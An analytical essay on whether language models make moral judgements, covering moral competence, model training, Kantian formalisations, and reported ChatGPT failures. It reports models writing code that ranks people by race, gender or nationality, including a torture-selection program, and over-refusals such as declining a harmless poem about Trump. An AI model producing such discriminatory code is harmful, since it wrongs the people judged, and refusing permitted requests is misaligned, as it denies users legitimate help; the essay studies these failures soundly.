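# Can AI systems make moral judgements? Duty, moral reasoning and failures of ethical framing in language models

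## What a moral judgement is, and how a language model produces an answer

A moral judgement is an assessment, based on reasons, of an act, a person or a policy as right, wrong, good, bad, required or forbidden. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* points out that even young children tell right from wrong and justify the difference by reasons, values or principles. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce text that resembles such judgements. If a user asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, a chatbot will usually give an answer, some reasons and a few qualifications. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in the model counts as judgement, or whether it only produces the kind of text that a judgement would produce.

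To follow that disagreement, a reader needs to know roughly what goes into a person's moral judgement and how a language model gets from a question to an answer.

### An error in the accounts

Suppose a colleague has overcharged a customer by £400. She writes to you, "Could you tidy up row 14 before Friday?" Row 14 records the overcharge, and she wants it to look as if the higher price was correct so that the manager doesn't ask about it.

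The first step is to notice that the message raises a moral question, even though its wording gives no hint of one. The ethical framing of a request includes both how someone presents it and whether the recipient treats it as a moral matter. Here the framing is purely clerical. A person who misses the moral question will change row 14 and think no more about it.

Then you have to find the morally relevant features, which are the facts that count for or against an act or a person's moral standing in it. The customer has lost £400 and does not know. The manager relies on the record. Your colleague is on a final warning, and last year she covered for a mistake of yours. The deadline falls on a Friday, but that is not morally relevant. You may also lack some relevant facts. A careful person would ask whether she has already refunded the money and row 14 is a leftover typing error, because then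 tidying it may be harmless.

The features support different answers, so you have to weigh them. Reasonable people could disagree about how much loyalty you owe her, but few would think it extends to the customer's money.

Finally you reach a verdict, and the verdict has to guide what you do. A verdict is the bare answer to a moral question, such as "wrong", without the reasons for it. Someone who concludes that altering the row would be wrong, and then alters it, has reached a verdict to no effect. (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, stretch the word to cover whatever outcome an AI system selects when it acts, so that for them the altered row would itself be a verdict.)

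Other writers divide the process differently. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, list four abilities: identifying morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Their list has no separate entry for noticing a moral issue, and it ends with the recommendation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, includes later stages. It distinguishes evaluating a moral situation from standing by the evaluation across contexts, and both of these from acting on it despite fear, risk or opposition. The choice of list affects what an experiment can show. A test built on a vignette, a short written case, may present the case as a moral one and supply the facts that matter, which leaves little to test besides the weighing and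 the verdict.

### The right thing, and the right reason

Moral duty is what morality requires of a person, whether or not they want to do it. Refusing to falsify row 14 is plausibly a duty. Taking your colleague out to lunch afterwards would be kind, but nobody could blame you for not doing it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also connect ethics to blame in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test language models on ethics. They say ethics concerns what one ought to do, such that failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. When they apply "ought" to a language model, they place the blame with the user or the developer, so "the model ought to have refused" can be true without the model being guilty of anything.

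Suppose two employees both refuse to change row 14. Amira refuses because the firm owes the customer £400. Ben refuses because the accounting software logs every edit and he is afraid of getting caught. In Immanuel Kant's terms, Amira acts from duty, while Ben's refusal merely conforms to duty. A manager who looks only at the row cannot tell them apart. The difference could show if the firm switched off the logging, because Ben might well make the change, while Amira would still have the same reason to refuse.

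In *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence in language models. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the cause, while moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Ben's refusal is performance without competence. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." The UAB Reporter article gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, whatever the day of the week. A competent system's answers would depend on whether the lie protects a party, but not on the day.

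Moral sensitivity is the narrower ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. In the row 14 case, it covers the part where you realise that the customer's £400 matters and the Friday does not.

"Competence" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and Ben passes that test if it is taken literally. The paper's framework for measuring competence is more demanding. According to MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, it covers identifying the relevant features, judging how important each one is, attaching moral reasons to them, combining them into a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, divides competence into an analytical part, which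 is recognising and understanding reasons, and a practical part, which is being disposed to act on them. He notes that either can exist without the other, since a person may know what is right and be disinclined to do it, or reason badly and still be disposed to behave well.

Moral competence can also be defined more strictly. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe that if the term applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. They also distinguish competence from moral agency, which involves bearing responsibility for one's conduct, and from moral status, which concerns whether something can be harmed or otherwise deserve moral consideration. A finding about one of the three does not carry over to the others.

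### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. After "Hiding the overcharge from the customer would be", a well-trained model puts a high probability on "wrong" or "dishonest" and almost none on "purple". For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

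P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because the software draws from probabilities, the same moral question can get different answers on different runs. How much the answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. Libert and colleagues report that temperature alone could move a model's rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A single quoted conversation therefore shows only one of the answers the model could have given. The formula also implies that if a model writes "wrong" and then its reasons, the written reasons cannot have helped to produce the verdict, because they did not exist yet, although the model does use the verdict when it computes the reasons.

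The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months to produce a "base model". The internet text used at this stage includes many advice columns, sermons and quarrels about money, although nobody gives the model lessons in ethics. Lazar thinks that models pick up some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict such text, but he finds this puzzling because the text also contains so much bad moral reasoning.

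A base model continues text, so given the message about row 14, it might produce the next message in the thread instead of an answer. Developers change this in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, and when those examples pair requests with suitable replies, the model learns to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. The reward depends on people's approval, and a person may approve of a moral answer because it is correct or because it sounds considerate. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described fine-tuning in its account of the model's "character training" as the part that turns a "predictive text model" into an assistant.

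Post-training also teaches models to decline requests. According to Libert and colleagues, refusing dangerous requests became a primary aim of training on human preferences and of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts against written principles. Developers can pursue that aim with fixed rules or with a more flexible approach. *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses in training, mostly favours the flexible approach. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are predictable and harder to manipulate, but says they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might learn more generally to protect itself instead of helping. The document describes Anthropic's intentions, and the company warns in it that Claude's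 behaviour may fall short of them.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model wrote out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans and a candle), compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. A model generates its chain of thought token by token, just as it generates the answer. Because the chain of thought comes first, it can influence the answer, which reasons written afterwards cannot do. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does so in a given case.

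### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose your colleague puts her request to a chatbot, which gives a good answer: it declines and suggests telling the customer. The model might have reproduced the moral of many similar stories in its training text. Refusal training might have made it more likely to decline whenever words like "hide" and "manager" occur together, in which case it would also refuse to help her hide the manager's birthday present. It might have produced the kind of reply that raters tend to reward. The answer might have come from a separate filter, which developers sometimes add to block harmful inputs or outputs, rather than from the model. Or the model might have based its answer on the customer's loss and the false record, as Amira did.

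A language model may answer a moral question by reasoning about it or by reproducing patterns from its training data, and the output can look the same. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these causes apart the facsimile problem. The problem is less pressing with people. Freire and colleagues note that we often explain a person's good performance by an underlying competence, but they argue that we cannot infer understanding from a language model's good outputs. That seems right for a single answer. It is less obvious for a large and varied set of answers, because a process that only reproduces patterns should eventually reach a case that those patterns don't cover.

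Several kinds of training can improve a language model's conduct. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a quite different test, where the model faces a dilemma itself and acts by calling software tools. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, also improved behaviour. The first result could be a sign of competence, since something learned from giving advice carried over to action, while the stories might work by giving the model a character to imitate. We cannot tell which of these happened from a lower rate of misconduct alone.

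### Two questions and the evidence for each

Whether a model gives good moral answers is a separate question from whether those answers are judgements. Ben shows that a good answer need not rest on the right reasons. A manager who thinks the matter over and sincerely concludes that customers who do not check their bills deserve to lose the money has still made a moral judgement, though a poor one. The quality of a model's answers therefore does not prove whether it is making judgements.

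Researchers mostly assess the quality of a model's answers by comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, as 52 of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues did. They also ask members of the public to rate a model's advice, or have philosophers list what a good analysis of a case should contain and score the model against that list. None of these methods requires assuming that each case has a single correct verdict. Reasonable people disagree about many dilemmas, and a grader can check whether an answer falls within the range they might accept, though only 10 of the surveyed papers did so.

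Deciding whether the answers are judgements takes some philosophical argument, because someone has to say what a judgement requires (a grasp of duty, perhaps, or feeling, or consciousness) before anyone can look for it. Experiments can then narrow down what causes the answers. Researchers reword a case while keeping every relevant feature, to see whether the verdict holds, or change a feature to see whether the verdict moves. This is the same test as switching off Ben's logging. They bury the overcharge in routine material to see whether the model picks it out. They also compare a model's stated reasons with its verdicts, its actions and its internal computations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), for instance, examined 13 models and found that some paired sophisticated moral justifications with choices typical of a much cruder stage of moral reasoning.

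Much of this evidence bears on both questions, since a model that changes its verdict when someone rewords the case is also giving a bad answer some of the time. How much behaviour can show about moral judgement remains in dispute. Libert and colleagues hold that a form of moral competence can be measured from behaviour alone, by checking that verdicts change when the relevant features of a case change and otherwise stay the same. Someone who thinks that judgement requires concern for the customer could accept all these measurements and still deny that the model had made a judgement.

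## Reported cases of models answering moral requests without weighing them

Clerical wording hid the moral question in the request about row 14. In some well-known failures, the moral question was obvious and the model still treated the request as a routine job. On 4 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steven Piantadosi, a computational cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a Twitter thread about prompts he had tried on it. Each prompt asked for a Python program.

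One prompt asked for code to decide from a person's race and gender whether they would make a good scientist. According to The Story Exchange, ChatGPT wrote code that accepted only white men. Another prompt asked for a program to decide, by country of origin, whether a person should be tortured. The Intercept reported that the answer was yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised Piantadosi to give the answer a "thumbs down", the button that sends feedback to the engineers. The company did not reply when The Story Exchange asked for comment. It claimed to have taken steps to filter out prejudiced responses, but admitted that undesirable answers would sometimes get through. Piantadosi remained sceptical, and told The Intercept that the outputs reflect companies' choices about how to train their models and on what data.

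A reporter at The Intercept then asked ChatGPT for code to find air travellers who pose a security risk. ChatGPT outlined a program that raised a traveller's risk score for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or for having visited those countries. The answer included two invented travellers. John Smith, an American who had been to Syria and Iraq, scored 3, and Ali Mohammad scored 4 because he was Syrian. On some attempts ChatGPT refused, saying such a program would be discriminatory and violate people's rights. It produced the same code when the reporter repeated the request.

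### What an evaluation would have had to ask

The good-scientist function would accept a white man who invents his data and reject a Black woman whose results other laboratories have repeated many times.

To avoid this, an evaluator would first have to notice that the request raises a moral question. With the requested rule, someone could type in anyone's details, get a verdict on that person, and use it to decide who gets a job or a grant.

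The evaluator would then have to ask what makes a scientist good. Honesty about results is one such trait, and it is moral as well as professional. Curiosity and rigour also matter. People might disagree about adding patience or mathematical talent, but any reasonable list would consist of things a scientist does or can do.

The next question is whether race and gender, the two inputs, have any bearing on the listed traits. One way to check is to hold the traits fixed and change the inputs. Grace's results would be no more reliable if she were white, and David's data would still be invented if he were a woman. Race and gender do help to predict who has become a scientist, partly because universities and employers excluded people on those grounds, but we can't infer from this who is good at the work.

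A careful evaluator would also want to know what the function is for, because the right response could depend on its purpose. Piantadosi was testing for bias, but a lecturer might want an example of discriminatory code to show a class, and an employer might want to screen applicants.

If neither race nor gender matters, a function that takes only those two inputs has to return the same result for everyone. After weighing the request, ChatGPT could have written that function and explained why the result never changes, declined, or offered to write one that takes evidence of honesty and rigour instead.

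The code Piantadosi received used the two inputs and returned a yes or a no, which shows that ChatGPT had handled the grammar of the request. The code contained no trait of a good scientist and no check on whether the inputs mattered, and ChatGPT did not ask about its purpose. The model may have registered these points internally, but the answer shows no sign of it.

The torture program goes wrong earlier, because the prompt presupposes that some people should be tortured and leaves open only which ones. International law forbids torture without exception. Even people who would allow an exception would want to know what the person had done or knew, and neither can be inferred from a country of origin. An evaluator should have rejected the presupposition or written a program that returns "no" for everyone.

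### How often generated code judges people by the wrong traits

Researchers soon tried the same kind of request many times. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) describes a function ChatGPT wrote to decide whether someone is a doctor based on race and gender, and a test with 100 randomly sampled occupations. Biased programs were common, and when the researchers told ChatGPT to remove the bias, 31% of the programs in one round still had it. Huang (2023) studied five models in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* and found that between 13.47% and 49.10% of the programs had gender bias.

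Later studies give the model more to work with than race and gender. *Bias Unveiled* (2024) introduced a testing system called Solar, and *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) extended the work. In one task, the model must complete a function that decides whether a person would suit journalism, given a description that lists gender and religion alongside field of study and communication skills. Solar then runs the finished code on several people who are identical except for one attribute, such as gender. It counts the code as biased if the results differ, as they did for one program that rejected transgender applicants.

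Rabbi and colleagues gave four models 343 such tasks, five times each. The share of working programs that were biased ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama to 60.58% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of the biased programs are very different from the good-scientist function. GPT-3.5-turbo's code depended on age, education or employment status more often than on race, and it is harder to show that those are irrelevant to a task. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

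Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, in *FairCoder*. They first showed each model an unbiased example, such as a function that scores doctors on medical knowledge, communication, compassion and problem solving. The model then had to write a similar function for another occupation, choosing from a list that mixed relevant traits with protected ones, such as race, that should not affect the decision. GPT-4o left race out of all its hiring functions and gender out of 96% of them. It did less well in college admissions, where it left out parents' income only 60% of the time. All the models gave higher scores to applicants whose parents held advanced degrees.

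GPT-4o had therefore largely stopped making Piantadosi's mistake in hiring functions, at least when it was given better traits to use, which Piantadosi had not provided. The models did worse when the judgement was less visible. When Du and colleagues asked them to invent sample people for testing a program, the models frequently made the high-risk HIV case a Black man.

Much real software contains no explicit rule about race. A programmer may instead write a machine-learning pipeline, which is code that trains a predictive program on past records, and choose which columns of those records the program can use. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) had ten models write both explicit rules and pipelines for seven sets of records on matters such as credit, employment and reoffending. The models could choose which columns to use. Sensitive attributes influenced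 the prediction in about 59% of cases when the models wrote explicit rules, and in about 88% when they wrote pipelines.

Bui and colleagues had also planted useless columns, including the person's favourite colour and favourite prime number. The models mostly dropped these. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the useless ones. Bui and colleagues infer that the models included the sensitive attributes deliberately. A more modest reading is that the models selected whatever might help to predict the outcome. Race, unlike a favourite colour, may help to predict whom a bank turned down in the past. The models seem able to filter for relevance without weighing whether it is fair to use what remains, and the good-scientist function also omits that step.

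There is less evidence on more recent models. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, two models that write out their reasoning. The prompts gave programming tasks and mentioned the user's nationality, gender or experience, which were irrelevant to the tasks. Traces of these details appeared in up to 65% of responses and up to 70% of the reasoning texts. A model can mention a detail without judging anyone by it, and these details were about the users themselves. Still, a model that writes out its reasoning evidently does not always set irrelevant personal details aside.

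Piantadosi's own prompt stopped working within weeks. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) reports that the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT replied that race and gender have no bearing on whether someone would be a good scientist, and named traits that do. None of the later studies repeats the exact request on a model from 2026. GPT-4o's record on a different task involving race suggests a relapse is unlikely.

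### Why ChatGPT might have written it

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told The Story Exchange that a language model cannot think or reason and only puts out text that is statistically likely given its data. On this view, the model made no moral evaluation because language models never make any. That would be equally true when a model answers well, so a bad answer is no special evidence for the view. Testing it would require a large set of altered cases. The narrower claim that the model made no moral evaluation on this occasion is much easier to believe, and the other explanations are mostly accounts of why it made none.

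Perhaps the model was following the form of a coding task. Programmers expect a function to use its inputs, so a request that supplies race and gender implies that the answer depends on them. If so, bias should fall when the model no longer has to use every input. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) made this comparison with GPT-4o. The model wrote functions to assess credit risk, and the researchers ran them on the records of 1,000 people, changing only the recorded sex. They counted a function as biased if this changed the result for more than 10% of the people. Sex biased 62% of the functions when the prompt told GPT-4o to use every attribute, compared with 21% when it could choose which ones to use.

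The form of the request therefore explains much of the result, but not all of it. When GPT-4o had the same freedom to choose, 78% of its functions for predicting who earns over $50,000 were biased by sex, and none by race. Sex may well help predict income, since men and women earn different amounts on average. Whether using it would be wrong depends on what someone does with the prediction, which the task did not specify.

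A third possibility is that safety training had taught ChatGPT how to talk about race but not how to write code about it. The way to test this is to ask the same question in both forms. *ChatGPT* (2023), an early evaluation, asked in plain English whether an Asian woman or a white man was more likely to be "the scientist in the USA". The chatbot called the comparison inappropriate and said that success depends on things like education, skills and experience. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* likewise rates ChatGPT's open-ended conversation as unbiased, unlike its programs. But safety training must have affected code to some extent, because ChatGPT refused The Intercept's requests for screening software on some runs, though not on others.

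The answer about the Asian woman also suggests a fourth explanation, that ChatGPT could produce the relevant considerations but nothing in the request for code prompted it to. A reminder should then help, but when Rabbi and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", GPT-3.5-turbo's share of biased programs rose from 60.58% to 72.65%. The share also rose for Google's codechat-bison and hardly changed for the other two models.

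A more specific procedure worked better. Before any coding began, Rabbi and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5-turbo sort the attributes in the task into those it required and those the code must not use. Other copies then wrote the program, checked it against the list and repaired it. This cut bias by 65.1% compared with a single copy writing the code alone, and the programs also became more accurate. The good-scientist function had lacked this sorting step. The result does not show that the model had learned to judge moral relevance, because the researchers had already settled the moral question by instructing it to restrict any attribute that the task did not explicitly require. Huang had earlier cut the share of GPT-4's code that was biased from 59.88% to 4.79% by feeding back test results, which also showed the model where the problem was.

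Rabbi and colleagues think a general appeal to fairness makes bias worse because step-by-step reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has already learned. Alternatively, the appeal may lead the model to adjust for race and gender on purpose. When GPT-3.5-turbo's code favoured a racial group, it tended to favour Black people. Du and colleagues found GPT models awarding extra points to women in male-dominated occupations and stating that this promotes gender diversity. Solar would flag such code as biased, just as it flags code that excludes transgender people. Some of the "bias" in these studies may therefore have a moral reason behind it, though a disputed one, and a bias score cannot distinguish it from code written with no thought of fairness.

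A mixture of the second and fourth explanations probably best accounts for the December 2022 function. The request looked like a routine exercise, and nothing in it prompted the model to address what makes a scientist good. This is a guess, because most of the supporting comparisons used other models.

### Refusals set off by a sensitive word

Models also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, in which they treat a harmless request as a moral problem and decline it. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a test of a claim that had circulated on Twitter. In mid-April 2023, ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about former President Trump. By early May it would write both.

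Writing a poem about a politician wrongs nobody, whether the poem is flattering, rude or dull. Even someone who thinks that a chatbot should stay out of politics would want the same answer for both men. The model seems to have answered differently because of the name. Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* traces this sort of behaviour to training in which people graded the model's answers, since the model could infer the wrong rules from those grades. Altman said at the time that the company was trying to make the default settings more neutral and that this was "harder than it sounds".

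The reply about the Asian woman and the white man, which looked sensible beside the Python function, is arguably another such case. The user asked about likelihood in one country, which has a statistical answer once you decide whether to compare the number of scientists in each group or the chance that a member of each group becomes one. A useful reply would have pointed out that ambiguity and given the figures. ChatGPT instead mistook a factual question for one about what people deserve, and told the user that it was inappropriate to ask.

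The same error can occur in code. A program that sends reminders for cervical screening has to take some account of sex, so a model that had learned to drop sex from every function would write a useless one. Studies that reward a model for leaving out protected attributes would not catch this unless they included tasks where the attribute matters. Du and colleagues recognised this problem in the case of age, which they did not treat as a protected attribute in their medical tasks because it affects the body and may change the treatment.

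It is hard to say how common over-refusal is now. Du and colleagues note that the 2023 model Llama2-7B often refuses questions that touch on sensitive attributes, and they cite OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. But a figure for Llama 2 is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and the poem example shows that a refusal can disappear within weeks. To measure the current rate, researchers would need to test current models on a large set of harmless requests that sound alarming. They would also need to report the rate of wrongful compliance, since a developer can lower either rate by letting the other rise.

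### What a single transcript can establish

Piantadosi's function shows that a model can give a fluent, working answer to a morally loaded request without any sign that it considered what the request was about. A model that can discuss discrimination may still fail to notice it in a programming task.

It does not tell us how often this happens. Suppose a model gives a disgraceful answer to some prompt once in every 100 runs. If 300 people try the prompt once each, the chance that at least one of them gets the disgraceful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That person posts a screenshot, and the other 299 have nothing to post. Borji took most of the examples in his archive from Twitter, which makes it a good record of the kinds of failure that occur and a poor guide to their frequency. (A low rate can still be too high. Piantadosi compared language models to a self-driving car that stays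 on the road 99.9% of the time, and said the other 0.1% was reason enough not to get in.)

Even a measured rate holds only for the settings tested. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased programs rose from 28.50% to 65.19% for CodeLlama and fell from 40.06% to 19.36% for Codechat-bison.

Details also get lost when people retell a case. The gHacks article *Racial Profiling and ChatGPT's Other Sins* describes the request as one for code "to check if someone would be a good scientist", with no mention of race or gender. A reader who tried that wording reported in the comments that ChatGPT had declined, saying that no program can measure qualities such as curiosity, creativity and critical thinking. The reader suspected that the article's claim was untested. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the two accounts are compatible, because the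 reader's prompt left out race and gender, the inputs that caused the problem.

One bad answer cannot show that a language model is incapable of moral evaluation. People also answer thoughtlessly when they are given a question as a routine task, and we do not conclude that they lack moral judgement. By the end of January 2023, ChatGPT was answering Piantadosi's prompt by naming traits that matter in a scientist. It may have improved at telling relevant traits from irrelevant ones, or OpenAI may have trained it to recognise a prompt that had embarrassed the company.

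## Whether a machine can reason from duty

If OpenAI only trained ChatGPT to recognise Piantadosi's prompt, ChatGPT's improved answer resembles Ben's refusal to change row 14. Both responses are right, but neither was given for the reasons that make it right. The distinction between Ben and Amira comes from Kant, who also proposed a test of what duty requires. The test looks so much like a computation that several people have tried to write it out for a machine. A machine version would have to give correct verdicts, and even if it did, somebody could deny that the machine was acting from duty.

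### Duty, maxims and the universal-law test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant begins with the good will, an overriding commitment to doing what morality requires. Wit and courage are good only in some circumstances, since a witty person can be cruel and a brave one unjust. Human beings experience morality as duty because they have desires that conflict with it, and a being without such desires would never feel a good will as a constraint.

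Kant's example of acting merely in conformity with duty is a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) quotes the passage. If the merchant is honest because honesty is good for trade, his conduct agrees with duty by luck, and he would cheat in a town where cheating paid better. Many readers find Kant cold for denying moral worth to help given out of love or sympathy. His defenders answer that a good person may have these feelings too, so long as the thought of duty would have been enough without them.

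Duty also differs from ordinary practical advice. "Leave now if you want to catch the 8.15 train" is a hypothetical imperative, and it no longer applies if you give up the trip. A categorical imperative applies to anyone with a rational will, whatever their aims. Kant thought that morality rests on a single categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways.

The version of Kant's categorical imperative that attracts programmers is the rule to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test in four steps. First, you state your maxim. Second, you treat it as a law of nature, so that everyone necessarily acts that way in those circumstances. Third, you ask whether you can conceive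 of acting on your maxim in such a world. Fourth, if you can, you ask whether you could rationally will to do so.

A maxim that fails at the third step gives you a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. If it fails only at the fourth, the duty is imperfect and requires you to do something sometimes and to some extent.

### A lying promise, step by step

Suppose Daniel needs £500 and knows he will never be able to pay it back. He thinks of asking a friend for a loan and promising to repay it by June.

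The borrower's maxim is "When I need money, I will promise to repay it, without intending to, in order to get a loan." This maxim does not contradict itself, and people act on it every day.

In the imagined world, it is a law of nature that everyone who needs money makes such promises, so everybody knows this happens.

Daniel then has to imagine getting the £500 in that world. He can get it only if his friend takes his word, but nobody there takes anyone's word about money, and the practice of promising could never have arisen. He is trying to conceive of a world that has promises for him to exploit but also has none, because everyone exploits them. The maxim fails at the third step, so Daniel has a perfect duty not to make the promise.

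The objection to the lie is that it only works if other people keep the rule Daniel is breaking. The objection doesn't depend on whether he would enjoy living in a world where everyone broke that rule, or on how much harm the lying would do.

A maxim of never helping anyone passes the third step, because a world without help is conceivable, but it fails the fourth. Daniel cannot avoid wanting his own happiness, and he will need other people's help to achieve it, so he cannot consistently will a world in which nobody helps anyone. He therefore has an imperfect duty to help others some of the time.

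### Writing the test for a machine

Computers are good at following rules, so a theory that produces rules seems well suited to them. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways the test might work. In the simplest, mere consistency, a program checks whether a maxim leads to a contradiction. According to *Deontological Machine Ethics*, such a test may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Daniel's maxim is not one of them, because the contradiction appears only when someone adds facts about lending, such as that people lend money to those they believe.

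The second approach adds common-sense knowledge of this kind. Most of this knowledge has exceptions, which ordinary logic handles poorly because a proven conclusion stays proven whatever premises you add. Common-sense reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, you might infer that a bird can fly, then drop that conclusion when you learn that it is a penguin. The third approach, coherency, treats moral deliberation as similar to revising a set of beliefs.

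Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) proposed in *Taking Principles Seriously* that machine learning should supply the facts and that principles written in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, should supply the ethics. They wanted to keep the two apart because facts about how people behave cannot by themselves establish how people ought to behave. One of their examples is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist abuse from Twitter users. In their scheme, an action plan specifies what the machine should do if certain facts hold. Each principle turns the plan into a test proposition, which must be true for the plan to be ethical.

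McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, sets out their version of the universal-law test as follows:

◇ₐ P[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

In words, agent a can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is possible (P) for everyone to take conditions C as a reason for action A, while a is in those conditions and does A. Suppose a wants to steal a watch. If everyone in that position stole one, shops would tighten their security until theft was nearly impossible. The thief cannot rationally believe that his plan would still work, so the plan fails the test. Kim and colleagues add a utilitarian principle, which requires that no available alternative produce more utility, and an autonomy principle, which requires that a plan be compatible with the plans of others.

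McDonald thinks these principles forbid both too much and too little. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, the autonomy principle forbids either of them to take it. He also describes two arrangements that satisfy all three principles but use people merely as means. In one, people buy self-driving cars under a contract that keeps them locked in unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number. In the other, everyone agrees that a car about to crash may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than the people inside. Kant's Humanity Formula, a different statement of the categorical imperative, forbids using people this way. McDonald doubts that a neural network could apply the formula, because it takes ethical insight to recognise what a person is and when someone is merely using one.

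McDonald's locked car example is better evidence against this formula than against Kant because, as he points out, Kim and colleagues test only whether a universal practice is conceivable, not whether anyone could rationally will it. He also objected that a machine would have to imagine a world in which everyone steals. This objection is weaker now than when he made it, before ChatGPT, because a current language model will readily describe what shops would do in that world. Another weakness of the watch example is that the verdict depends on shops' security. If insurers covered every loss and no shop hired guards, the same theft might pass the test.

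Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, offers a fuller version called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). It follows the reading of Kant on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. Olson prefers this reading partly because testing only whether a world where everyone adopted the maxim is conceivable would not rule out murder. Universal lying would destroy the convention that promising depends on, but murder depends on no convention, so a world full of murderers is conceivable.

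In FULL, a maxim M is permissible for agent a if and only if no contradiction follows from

Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M)

where UL(M) is the maxim as a universal law. Olson's example is Karli, who considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travelling. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof then needs three background facts:

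- Somebody besides Karli wants travel money.
- A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, the other person who wants to travel makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises, so Karli's promise cannot get her the money. If she wills the law and also acts on her maxim, she wills that her promise will both fail and succeed. FULL does not allow a rational agent to will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

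The other proofs are similar. In one, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. In the universal world, somebody who wants the job more than they want Karli alive murders her first. In another, Karli plans never to help anyone, so she wills a world where nobody helps her. Olson assumes that nobody can stay alive without some help and that an agent must be alive to will anything, so Karli wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

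This is attractive because the background facts don't include the claim that lying or murder is wrong. But the third fact about promises is false as stated, because people break promises every day and lenders still lend. Taken literally, it would make Karli's promise useless in the actual world too. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional failures, and hopes to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. The problem of exceptions that Powers raised in 2006 remains unsolved.

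I doubt that the murder proof gives the right reason for its verdict either.

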